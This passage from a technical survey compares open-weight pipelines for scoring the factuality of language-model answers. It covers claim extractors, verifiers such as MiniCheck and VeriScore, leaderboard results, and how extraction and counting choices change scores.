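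The first version of VeriScore used closed models, and scoring 400 answers cost $1,038. Song and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, to imitate GPT-4's extractions, using 95 percent of the 99,592 examples they collected. About a third of the examples were sentences labeled as having no verifiable claim, so the model could also learn when to extract nothing.

Mistral's output was identical to GPT-4's for 131 of 300 test sentences. Two of the researchers compared the other 169 pairs and found GPT-4 slightly better, though they often disagreed about which output was better. Mistral sometimes dropped small words that made a claim specific, put several facts into one claim, or extracted claims from text after the marked sentence. It is also slow, taking about four hours to extract claims from 400 answers on one Quadro RTX 8000 graphics card, because it handles each sentence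 separately.

### The same answers, different scores

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured how much a FActScore depends on the extractor. They took the biographies that twelve models wrote for the 2023 FActScore study, split them into claims using several methods, and checked all the claims with the same open verifier, LLaMA with the non-parametric model. The average score ranged from 24.1 to 35.3 percent across these methods.

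They also proposed DecompScore, which measures the splits themselves. It is the average number of claims per answer that the original sentence supports. A language model checks each claim against its source sentence, without consulting Wikipedia. An extractor gets a high DecompScore by producing many claims without adding information that isn't in the sentence.

| Splitting method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore (percent) |
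|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3 |
| Same examples, different instruction | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9 |
| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking data set | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis of the sentence | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 |
| Grammar software, with a model rewriting its output | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 |
| Wanner and colleagues' own examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0 |

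The lowest score comes from the grammar software, which produces claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. Among the other methods, the average score varies by only 2.3 points, even though the number of claims varies by more than a factor of two.

Scores for individual models vary more. GPT-4's score ranges from 51.1 to 56.1 percent across extractors, excluding the grammar software. The order of two models can also change. The WiCE prompt puts InstructGPT 0.4 points above Alpaca 65B, while Wanner and colleagues' own method puts it 3.9 points below. Anyone comparing two subject models should use the same extractor for both and not rely on a lead of a few points until a second extractor confirms it.

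Their method follows Bertrand Russell's idea that the simplest facts give one property of a thing or one relation between things. They split FActScore's 21 example sentences again by hand on this principle and put the new examples in the prompt. In the first two rows of the table, changing the instruction while keeping the examples had almost no effect. This suggests that the new examples made the difference, so someone adapting an extractor should probably start with the examples.

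A high DecompScore doesn't guarantee a good split. Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that an extractor could raise the score by repeatedly paraphrasing the same true claim. The measure also has no direct penalty for omissions.

Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting every claim that the original sentence doesn't support. With FActScore's prompt, this raised the average score from 35.3 to 38.0 percent. ChatGPT gained 7.7 points and InstructGPT only 0.4, probably because ChatGPT gave many more replies saying it had no information. Much of the gain may come from removing claims that the extractor drew from these replies. Deleting unsupported claims should also remove those copied from the prompt's example, which is the suspected fault in OpenFActScore.

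Medical answers produce much larger differences. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) studied 300 answers by doctors on a Reddit forum, which a language model had expanded with explanations and expressions of sympathy. FActScore's prompt worked badly on these answers. For example, one sentence recommended a specialist if certain tests were rare, but the extracted claim dropped the condition and read "The tests are rare."

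MedScore's extraction prompt describes common faults and how to avoid them. The extractor should keep conditions attached to advice, replace vague references, leave out remarks about the conversation, and turn instructions into statements that a source could confirm. The prompt also includes the text around the sentence being processed and eight examples, corrected by hand where necessary.

| Extractor | Claims per answer | Answers with no claims (percent) | Score against medical texts (percent) | Score from GPT-4o's own knowledge (percent) |
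|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 0 | 45.3 | 32.0 |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 0 | 63.0 | 70.5 |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7 | 65.2 | 81.9 |

Changing the extractor moved the score by 20 points with one verifier and by 50 with the other. Two annotators checked the claims extracted from three of the answers and judged 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, 28 of MedScore's 39, and 9 of VeriScore's 10. Three answers are far too few for precise error rates, but the pattern is consistent with how the extractors were designed. VeriScore's extractor produces mostly valid claims but ignores advice, which makes up much of a doctor's answer.

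The comparison with VeriScore also changes both the method and the model. Huang and colleagues ran MedScore on GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, and VeriScore on its open Mistral extractor, so some of MedScore's advantage may come from the stronger model. MedScore's prompt would need testing on an open model before anyone used it with one. The comparison with FActScore is cleaner because both prompts ran on GPT-4o-mini.

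### Small open extractors

DecMetrics measures a split in three ways, using a small model trained to decide whether one text supports another. Completeness is the probability that the claims, joined together, support the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original supports. The third measure, semantic entropy, detects repetition by putting overlapping claims into the same group:

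Semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Four separate claims give log 4, or about 1.39, while four versions of the same claim give 0.

Huang used these measures to train three versions of T5, an older open model. The models first learned from example splits, then from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates different outputs and training makes those with a higher reward more likely. The reward was the sum of the three measures.

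| Extractor | Parameters | Completeness (percent) | Correctness (percent) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 12 billion | 80.1 | 80.1 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 24.4 | 10.8 | 2.62 |
| T5, large | 780 million | 93.7 | 99.0 | 0.28 |
| T5, base | 250 million | 92.7 | 99.7 | 0.26 |
| T5, small | 80 million | 91.4 | 98.9 | 0.23 |

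The smallest of these models would run on an ordinary laptop, and its completeness is within about four points of Qwen's. But the test uses the same measures as the training reward, which favors the T5 models. The test is also easy, because the reference splits average about 1.5 claims per input. An extractor that returned every input unchanged would do very well on completeness and correctness. Two separate claims give an entropy of 0.69, so an average of 0.28 suggests that the large T5 model often returned its input whole. These results are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a dense biography.

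Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a larger extractor, Llama-3.1-8B, to produce claims that suit a particular verifier. The model receives the question, the sentence and two sentences on either side. It works through four steps in a single call:

1. Find the part of the sentence that a source could confirm.
2. Rewrite it so that it makes sense alone, with names in place of pronouns.
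3. Identify relationships that the claims must preserve, such as cause, time or negation.
4. Write the claims.

In the sentence about Solvang, the second step would replace "she" and "it", and the third would record that she left because of the closure.

The model first learned from 13,700 examples written by Llama-3.1-405B. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward had three equal parts. One was for correct formatting, and another came from a larger Llama model that checked each claim against a list of quality criteria. The third depended on the verifier, an open model named Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B:

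Verifier reward = 1 − (p − t)²

Here t is 1 if the sentence is truly supported and 0 if it isn't, and p is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier assigns to the claims. If a sentence yields two claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, p is 0.6. The reward is then 0.84 if the sentence is supported and 0.64 if it is not.

The next table gives average results over six tests. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts, so a verifier can't do well by always giving the more common label.

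| Extractor | Macro-F1 (percent) | Claims per input |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with FActScore's prompt | 65.5 | 22.9 |
| VeriScore's trained Mistral-7B | 68.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with VeriScore's prompt | 69.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the four-step prompt | 69.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with the four-step prompt | 71.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B with the four-step prompt | 71.1 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 71.8 | 8.1 |

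The trained 8B model did slightly better than a model fifty times its size with the same prompt. But compared with the untrained version, training improved results only on the four biography tests, by 2.0 to 7.5 points, and lowered them by 1.3 and 0.8 points on the two tests with other subjects. The reinforcement learning had used the same kind of biographies, so users with other material should test the trained model against the plain prompt. Magomere and colleagues offer their code only on request.

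Their experiments also show a risk in optimizing an extractor only for its verifier. When the reward depended only on formatting and the verifier's results, the model learned to split sentences less, producing 1.5 claims per sentence instead of 2.0. Its macro-F1 rose by 5 points on one set of biographies but fell by almost 4 on FELM, a set of general-knowledge answers.

### Keeping qualifiers without losing detail

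VeriScore keeps all necessary details in one claim, so a single wrong detail makes the whole claim fail. Suppose a model writes that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two claims. If only the year is wrong, the second claim fails and the score is 1/2.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores the core of each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and attaches details such as time or scope as separate qualifiers. The population fact becomes one triple with two qualifiers. The verifier receives the complete fact but must identify which part is wrong. The program counts the triple and each qualifier separately, and counts repeated parts only once. The location of France adds a fourth part to the text, so a wrong year gives a score of 3/4.

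Liu and colleagues used only open-weight models. On 157 of the ChatGPT biographies labeled in 2023, with Qwen3.5-397B as extractor and verifier, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 8.2 points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore and 8.5 for RefChecker, an earlier scorer that uses triples without qualifiers. TriQua had the smallest average difference with all five models they tried, but it never beat VeriScore by more than a point. When they counted each fact as a whole, TriQua's average difference rose to 9.2, so the gain seems to come from partial credit. The human labels are also based on finely split claims, which may favor a scorer that counts small parts.

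They then had two open-weight judges from different developers assess the extracted facts. The judges decided whether the original text supported each fact and whether a reader could understand it alone. These are the results for LongFact, a set of long answers on varied subjects:

| Scorer | Supported by the text, Qwen3.5 (percent) | Supported by the text, GLM-5 (percent) | Clear on its own, Qwen3.5 (percent) | Clear on its own, GLM-5 (percent) |
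|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 92.9 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 92.4 |
| VeriScore | 97.0 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| TriQua | 98.5 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 94.2 |

VeriScore's claims are the easiest to understand on their own, but the extractor sometimes adds context that the text doesn't contain. TriQua's facts stay closer to the text but leave more references unclear. Qwen3.5 judged claims it had extracted itself, but GLM-5, the other judge, ranked the scorers in the same order on both questions. On biographies, both judges found at least 99 percent of every scorer's facts supported by the text, so a test on biographies alone would have missed the differences between scorers.

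### When splitting doesn't help

A short claim may not need splitting. Liu and colleagues tested this on ClearFacts, where each claim comes with its evidence and needs one verdict. Checking the claim whole gave an F1 score of 86.2 percent with the largest Qwen model, against 85.9 for TriQua. With a smaller Qwen model the gap was wider, 87.6 against 83.5. Huang tested seven older fact-checking models, and all seven became less accurate when the large T5 model split the claims first. When GPT-4 split them, three improved, three got worse and one stayed the same.

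The likely cause is that these tests counted a claim as supported only if the verifier accepted every part. If a verifier correctly accepts each true part 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will accept a true claim with five parts only 77 percent of the time. Factual precision doesn't have this problem, because one wrong verdict changes the number of supported claims by only one.

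Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared splitting with whole-answer judging more directly. A judge received a question, a reference answer and an answer to assess, and labeled the assessed answer supported, partially supported or unsupported. One prompt told the judge to split the answer into claims and check each against the reference. Another gave it a rubric covering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and told it not to split anything. A third told it to split the reference into claims and check whether the answer covered each one. Each version used a single call and similarly detailed instructions.

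The tests used 200 questions from each data set, with two answers per question. One answer was an exact copy of the reference. In TruthfulQA, the other was a false answer, usually a common misconception. In ASQA, whose questions have several correct answers, the other answer contained only the first half of them and was labeled "partially supported".

| Judge | TruthfulQA, answer split | TruthfulQA, whole answer | TruthfulQA, reference split | ASQA, answer split | ASQA, whole answer | ASQA, reference split |
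|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | Not tested | 71.5 | 81.0 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 |

(All figures are percentages of correct labels.)

On misconceptions, splitting the answer did slightly better than the rubric with every judge, though the difference was statistically significant only for Sonnet and Gemini. On ASQA, it did worse than the rubric by 7.3 to 15.5 points. A list of the claims in an answer doesn't show what the answer leaves out, so a judge can confirm every claim and overlook that half the content is missing. GPT-4.1 recognized 16 percent of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, but 87 percent when it split the reference.

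The gap remained when Zhang tried a splitting prompt that asked for completeness, which the rubric mentioned and the main splitting prompt did not. On 50 ASQA answers, Opus got 78 percent right with this new prompt, compared with 88 to 94 percent with different wordings of the rubric.

A smaller test shows how much the results depend on what the label means. Zhang labeled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered supported. One gave only the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution, while the reference also covered its passage by Congress. The next table gives the number of correct labels out of 60 for two of the three judges in this test. The methods rank in the same order for Opus, the third judge, under each set of labels.

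| Judge and labels | Answer split | Whole answer | Reference split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, original labels | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1, Zhang's labels | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, original labels | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, Zhang's labels | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The order reverses because, under Zhang's labels, a judge scores higher for accepting a correct but incomplete answer. Splitting the answer and judging it whole differ by only one or two answers, and one person did all the labeling, so these results can't establish which method is better. They do show that the same judge can score better or worse depending on whether "supported" means correct or complete.

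The ASQA result is no reason to stop splitting answers when measuring factual precision, which concerns only correctness. To measure completeness, a scorer needs a list of what the answer should contain, and splitting a reference provides one. But that list can be too demanding. When Zhang tested answers written by Claude models, the judges that split the reference accepted only 16 to 38 percent of the full answers as complete.

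All four of Zhang's judges were closed models, and each split the text into claims and checked them in one call, with the reference supplied. An open pipeline with a separate extractor, search step and verifier could behave differently.

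## Verifying each claim with an open model

Users can verify claims with open models in three ways. They can prompt a general chat model, which needs no training. They can run a small model trained only to check whether evidence supports a claim, which uses very little compute per claim. Or they can run a model that extracts and checks all the claims in an answer at once, which saves the most time on long answers.

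### Prompting a general chat model

When the prompt asks for true or false, as OpenFActScore's does, the program can take the verdict from the text of the reply or compare the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" as its first word.

These two readings can disagree. Suppose the claim is that Ingrid Solvang's field guide won a national book prize, and the passages describe the book but mention no prize. In this made-up example, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.40 as the first word of its answer, "True" 0.35 and "False" 0.25.

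| Reading | Steps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The model starts with the likeliest word and writes "The passages do not mention a prize." The program finds neither "true" nor "false", so it applies the fallback rule in Min's code, which looks for words such as "not". | Not supported |
| Probabilities | The program ignores "The" and computes 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.25) = 0.58 for "True". | Supported |

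If the model always replies with one of the two words, and always picks the likelier one, both readings give the same verdict.

Reading the verdict from the generated text works with any model, including closed ones whose owners don't reveal probabilities. Comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false" always produces a verdict and shows how close the decision was. A user can raise the threshold above 0.5 to make the verifier stricter, or ask a person to check the claims near the threshold. The program should count variants such as "true" and "True" together. It should also flag claims for which both answers have a low probability, because the model would probably have written something else.

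The score can also use the probabilities directly, by averaging them. If three claims have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 gives a factual precision of 67 percent, while the average probability is 57 percent. The average is only meaningful if the probabilities are well calibrated, so that about 60 percent of the claims with a probability of 0.6 are supported. When Magomere and colleagues trained their extractor, they tried one reward that applied a threshold to each claim and another that used the probabilities themselves.

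### Two labels or three

A verifier can label each claim "supported" or "unsupported", or it can split the unsupported claims into those the evidence contradicts and those it doesn't settle. With three labels, Solvang's wrong birth year would be "contradicted" and her prize "inconclusive". The score is the same, but a user who sees many inconclusive claims knows to check the search step.

Song and colleagues compared the two options on 320 claims that human annotators had checked against Google results. The annotators found 176 supported, 135 inconclusive and 9 contradicted. Four models then labeled the same claims, once with each set of labels. To calculate the F1 scores below, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported".

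| Model | Supported claims, two labels | Unsupported claims, two labels | Supported claims, three labels | Unsupported claims, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B (open weights) | 81.7 | 68.6 | 80.7 | 68.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.9 | 75.8 | 82.6 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.9 | 69.6 | 81.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 64.9 | 84.1 | 73.1 |

(All figures are F1 scores out of 100.)

Three of the four models did better with two labels, including Mixtral, the only open one, though its difference is small enough to be chance. Two labels are therefore a sensible default for an open chat model. If the third label is needed, it is worth testing both prompts, since GPT-4o did 8 points better on unsupported claims with three labels.

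Song and colleagues also told the models to put the verdict between hash signs, which makes it easy to find in a longer reply. Claude 3 Opus sometimes left the signs out, and the researchers fixed this by putting the search results first in the prompt and the claim and instruction last.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer chat models write out their reasoning before the verdict, so the probability of the first word doesn't indicate whether the model judges the claim true. Searching the whole reply for "true" can also give the wrong verdict, because a model may write "if this were true" before rejecting a claim.

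As with extraction, the simplest solution is to turn the reasoning off. If reasoning improves accuracy enough to keep it, the prompt can ask for the verdict after a fixed marker, and the program can read only the text after that marker. The program can also compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" at that point, but these are often close to 0 or 1 because the model has already reached its answer in the reasoning. If a reply reaches the output limit without a verdict, the program should count it separately instead of guessing a label.

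A small model can also learn to reason in a fixed format. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to write its reasoning and then its verdict. The 24,100 training examples were what remained of a human-labeled dataset after the removal of about 21 percent of the examples, those where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label. Some of the removed examples may have been mislabeled. Others were probably difficult claims that GPT-4o-mini misjudged, and a small model could have learned the most from those.

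### How MiniCheck learned to combine evidence

A claim often needs evidence from more than one sentence, and a checker that looks for a single matching sentence will misjudge it. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained small open models to check such claims. Labeled examples of real errors were too scarce for training, so they used GPT-4 to write synthetic ones.

Their first method starts with a claim written by a person:

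1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts. One might be that Solvang's field guide appeared in 1968.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when combined, such as "The guide appeared in the year the botanical garden built its greenhouse" and "The garden built its greenhouse in 1968."
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all the sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
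4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences. If the other sentence and the remaining facts don't support the missing fact, this document does not support the claim.
5. The program combines the facts into shorter claims and labels them too. A claim with three facts gives seven combinations.

The two documents cover the same things and share many words, but the claim has a different label for each. A model can't get both labels right by matching words. It has to detect that only one document gives the year of the greenhouse, and connect that year to the book.

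Documents written by GPT-4 may not resemble real ones, so the second method starts with documents written by people. GPT-4 summarizes each third of a document in one sentence. The pipeline then deletes one sentence at a time from each third and checks which facts in its summary the remaining text still supports. It also pairs each summary with the other two thirds of the document, which may support some of the same facts in different words.

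The two methods produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing data set for testing whether one text follows from another, and trained three models. The largest is based on Flan-T5 and has 770 million parameters.

The MiniCheck paper introduces LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten sets of human-labeled claims, with each claim paired with a document to check it against. Verifiers are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. MiniCheck reached 74.7 percent, compared with 75.3 for GPT-4 and 70.4 for AlignScore, the best earlier specialized checker.

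Checking all 13,000 or so test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4, more than 400 times as much. These figures use OpenAI's 2024 prices and a graphics card rented for $0.80 an hour, so the ratio will be different today. MiniCheck still needs little computing time, since $0.24 pays for only 18 minutes on that card.

MiniCheck matched GPT-4 on the benchmark as a whole but trailed it by about 5 points on FactCheck-GPT, scoring 74.7 percent to GPT-4's 79.9. This gap matters for claim-by-claim scoring because FactCheck-GPT is the only dataset in the benchmark that already consists of atomic claims, so it is the most similar to what such a scorer checks.

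When there are several passages, MiniCheck (Tang et al.) checks a claim against each one separately and accepts it if any one of them supports it. A claim that needs facts from two passages will therefore fail. Unsupported claims also get more chances to pass. If the verifier wrongly accepts 5 percent of them per passage, and its errors are independent, it will accept 23 percent with five passages. Putting the passages into one document avoids both problems, if the model can read a text that long.

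### Bespoke-MiniCheck and the benchmark in 2026

Bespoke Labs, a company that prepares training data, made a larger version with Tang. According to Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, the training data again consisted of 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from ANLI, but Llama-3.1-405B, rather than GPT-4, wrote the synthetic ones. The checker is fine-tuned from InternLM2.5, another open model. It can read documents of up to 32,000 tokens and checks more than 500 per minute on one A6000 graphics card. The license forbids commercial use without a separate agreement.

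Users can read its verdicts in both of the ways described above. In one example, the document describes students in a library studying for final exams, and the claim is that they are preparing for an examination. Through Ollama, a program for running open models locally, the model outputs "Yes". Bespoke Labs' own software returns a probability of 0.984. For the claim that the students are on vacation, the results are "No" and 0.011.

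Bespoke Labs' product page, *Bespoke MiniCheck*, gives the model a score of 77.4 percent on LLM-AggreFact and places it at the top of the leaderboard, but that ranking is out of date. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that "decision models" held the top five places by November 15, 2026. These models give a probability for each permitted answer and don't write any text. *A New Type Of LLM On The Block* (Papp, 2026) points out that people often use language models to classify something rather than to write, and decision models are designed for classification.

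*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reports that LLM-AggreFact's maintainers added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, to the benchmark after the MiniCheck paper. Models tend to do well on RAGTruth, so the table also gives averages for the original ten datasets, calculated from the published scores.

| Verifier | Parameters | Original ten sets | All eleven sets | FactCheck-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
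| GPT-4 (tested in 2024) | Not published | 75.3 | Not given | 79.9 |
| MiniCheck | 770 million | 74.7 | Not given | 74.7 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | Not given | 77.4 | Not given |
| Nimble v4 | 9 billion | 76.7 | 77.8 | 80.1 |
| d1-ultra | Not given | 77.4 | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Not given | 77.9 | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 77.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 78.2 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
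| Nimble v4 Max | 27 billion | 78.4 | 79.5 | 80.2 |

(Scores are balanced accuracy in percent.)

On the original sets, the best model is now almost 4 points ahead of MiniCheck and 3 points ahead of the 2024 GPT-4. On FactCheck-GPT, the best of these models is less than a point ahead of GPT-4, and three of them are behind it.

Small differences on the leaderboard mean little. The top five models are within one point of each other, while Hobbs and Hinson calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of about two points for their own system's average. Nimble v4's 0.4-point lead over Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B is too small to justify replacing a verifier that already works. The test labels are also public, so any of the newer models may have been trained on them.

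Older checkers are still in use. *InFi-Check* (2026) included MiniCheck among its baselines and called it the state of the art for yes-or-no checking. It reports an average macro-F1 score of 81.4 percent for MiniCheck on six datasets, which can't be compared with the figures in the table because they use a different metric.

Some decision models run on an ordinary computer. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3* describes an earlier version of Nimble as an add-on to the open model Qwen3.5-9B. That version's license also excludes commercial use. Ollama (2026) added support for decision models in September and measured an average of 91 milliseconds per decision for Nimble 9B on a MacBook Pro. But the test was a game of Pac-Man, and checking a claim against several passages of evidence would probably take longer.

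### Similar accuracy, different scores

Two verifiers with almost the same balanced accuracy can give very different factuality scores. Hobbs and Hinson combined three unnamed commercial models in GauntletScore and also tested each one alone on 2,992 claims from the benchmark. Of the three, Reader A is a decision model and Reader C is a general-purpose model.

| Model | Supported claims accepted (percent) | Unsupported claims rejected (percent) | Balanced accuracy (percent) |
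|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5 | 67.8 | 78.7 |
| Reader C | 79.7 | 79.5 | 79.6 |

Suppose the evidence really supports 60 percent of an answer's claims. With these error rates, the expected machine score is:

Reader A: 0.60 × 0.895 + 0.40 × (1 − 0.678) = 66.6 percent

Reader C: 0.60 × 0.797 + 0.40 × (1 − 0.795) = 56.0 percent

The models are one point apart in balanced accuracy but more than ten points apart in the factuality scores they would give. Reader A's score is too high because it accepts a third of the unsupported claims, and Reader C's is too low because it rejects a fifth of the supported ones. Anyone choosing a verifier should therefore ask for both error rates, which the leaderboard's averages don't show.

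GauntletScore reached 79.51 percent, about the same as Nimble v4 Max. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system and keep its code and prompts private, so it is more useful here for its data on error rates than as a verifier to copy.

### VeriScore's verifier

VeriScore's open verifier is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Song and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-4o. They chose GPT-4o after testing four models on 320 human-labeled claims, because they judged its results the most balanced when using three labels.

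The reported results make the choice of GPT-4o as teacher look doubtful. Claude 3 Opus with two labels was 0.2 points worse than GPT-4o on supported claims but 2.7 points better on unsupported ones, so it had the higher average and the smaller gap between the two groups. These differences are small for 320 claims, so GPT-4o may have been just as good, but the test doesn't show that it was the best teacher.

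GPT-4o then labeled 13,403 new claims using search results. Song and colleagues merged its three labels into two, which gave 9,996 supported and 3,407 unsupported claims, and used 85 percent of the claims for training. They included each unsupported claim three times so that the model would not learn to favor the more common label. The trained verifier checks 10,000 claims in about two hours.

This verifier's accuracy is unclear. The main text gives it an F1 score of 84.1 on the human-labeled claims, but the table cited there lists that score for GPT-4o with three labels and has no row for Llama. Users who plan to rely on the open version should test it first.

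### Extracting and verifying in one pass

A typical answer has 14 sentences and 23 claims, so VeriScore needs 14 calls to the extractor, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verifier. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 37 model calls with one.

Their program searches Google for each sentence of the answer and combines the results, which come to about 4,000 tokens. An eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 then reads the answer and the results, and writes a list of claims with a label for each.

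The model was trained on about 9,000 answers, with VeriScore's claims and labels as the correct output. Because VeriScore searches for each claim rather than each sentence, the training had two stages. The model first learned with the evidence VeriScore had found, and then with a mixture in which 40 percent of the examples had results from sentence searches.

Its scores for individual answers have a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's, and its average scores for different subject models have a correlation of 0.94. The labels of single claims agree less well:

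| Result for each VeriScore claim | VeriFastScore (percent) | GPT-4o with three examples (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Same claim, same label | 66.0 | 19.3 |
| Same claim, different label | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Claim missing | 15.0 | 71.2 |

When both programs extracted the same claim, they labeled it differently about 21 percent of the time. Different search results explain only part of this disagreement. When VeriFastScore received the evidence from claim searches, the labels still differed for about 18 percent of the shared claims, although that test also included other answers. VeriFastScore is therefore better suited to ranking models than to deciding whether a particular claim is supported.

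GPT-4o did poorly in this test. It returned no claims for about 29 percent of the answers, and its scores correlated only weakly with VeriScore's (0.33), even though the run cost about $300. But the comparison favored VeriFastScore, which was trained on thousands of VeriScore's outputs, while GPT-4o saw three examples. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and the result doesn't show that current closed models would fail. It is still a reason to check for empty outputs when prompting any model to do both steps at once.

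Rajendhran also checked by hand 401 claims that VeriFastScore had extracted from 21 answers. All the claims came from the text, but 8.5 percent had the wrong label. About three-quarters of the errors were unsupported claims that the model had labeled as supported, so the labels would make precision about 4 points too high. The model missed claims in 29 percent of the answers. In half of those answers, it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so a user should check that the claims cover the whole answer.

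The paper reports that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, but its average times show a smaller gain:

| Step | VeriScore (seconds) | VeriFastScore (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 21.4 | 13.5 |
| Extraction and verification | 83.0 | 9.5 |
| Total | 104.4 | 23.0 |

By these figures it is 4.5 times as fast. The higher number may be an average of the speedups for individual answers, but the paper doesn't explain it. Search now takes more than half the total time, so speeding up the model would help less than speeding up the search.

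VeriFastScore's published recall formula also differs from VeriScore's. It divides the number of verifiable claims by K, while VeriScore counts only the supported ones. Suppose an answer has 20 verifiable claims, 10 of them supported, and K is 20. VeriScore's F1@K is 0.50 and VeriFastScore's is 0.67, even if they agree on every label. The two scores are comparable only when calculated with the same formula.

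Rajendhran and colleagues also tried training a model to predict the score directly, without a list of claims. Its accuracy was 75 percent on the training data but 45 percent on the test data, so they gave up on the idea.

### Open verifiers with closed teachers

Most of these verifiers have open weights but learned from a closed model.

| Verifier | Origin of the training labels |
|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Examples written with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, plus ANLI |
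| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Examples written by Llama-3.1-405B, plus ANLI |
| VeriScore's verifier | GPT-4o |
| VeriFastScore | VeriScore, whose labels come from GPT-4o or a model trained on its labels |
| ThinknCheck | Human labels that GPT-4o-mini agreed with |

Such a verifier can inherit its teacher's errors. If GPT-4o tends to accept a claim when the evidence is about the right person but the wrong decade, a model trained on its labels will probably learn to do the same. VeriFastScore made mistakes of this kind, though nobody has traced them to GPT-4o. The risk is greatest when the teacher labels existing claims, as it did for VeriScore. MiniCheck's labels depend less on GPT-4's judgment, because many of them follow from which sentence the pipeline removed.

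VeriFastScore, the student model, doesn't reproduce every mistake made by its teacher, VeriScore. One answer in the VeriFastScore data included a warning that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can cause sudden rainstorms. VeriScore turned this into the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to rainstorms, while VeriFastScore extracted it correctly.

Shared errors also make some comparisons misleading. If VeriScore's open verifier agrees with GPT-4o on 95 percent of claims, the training worked, but both models may be wrong about the same claims. Checking against human labels is the only direct way to find such errors, although a verifier from an unrelated model family may help.

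Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B shows that good results don't require a closed teacher. Its results can't settle whether Llama was a better teacher than GPT-4, because Bespoke Labs also used a larger model and selected its data by methods it has not published.

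## Choosing the evidence and the counting rules

A scorer with a good extractor and verifier still needs a body of evidence and a set of counting rules. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of training language models to be more factual. They found that the choice of evidence and counting rules can change a score by more than the differences people want to measure.

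### Five training methods, one scorer

The gains reported for all five methods were measured with different models, test questions and scorers. Amatya and colleagues used each method to train the same open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored the long answers with VeriScore, which checks every claim against ten web search results. The prompts were 495 requests for biographies from the FActScore data and 253 fact-seeking instructions known as Alpaca-Fact.

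| Method | What the training favors |
|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with higher factual precision |
| FactAlign | Answers with a high F1@100, and sentences that the evidence supports |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, refusals instead of wrong answers, and accurate reasoning |
| FactGRPO, the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Factual precision and relevance, with an optional bonus for more supported claims |
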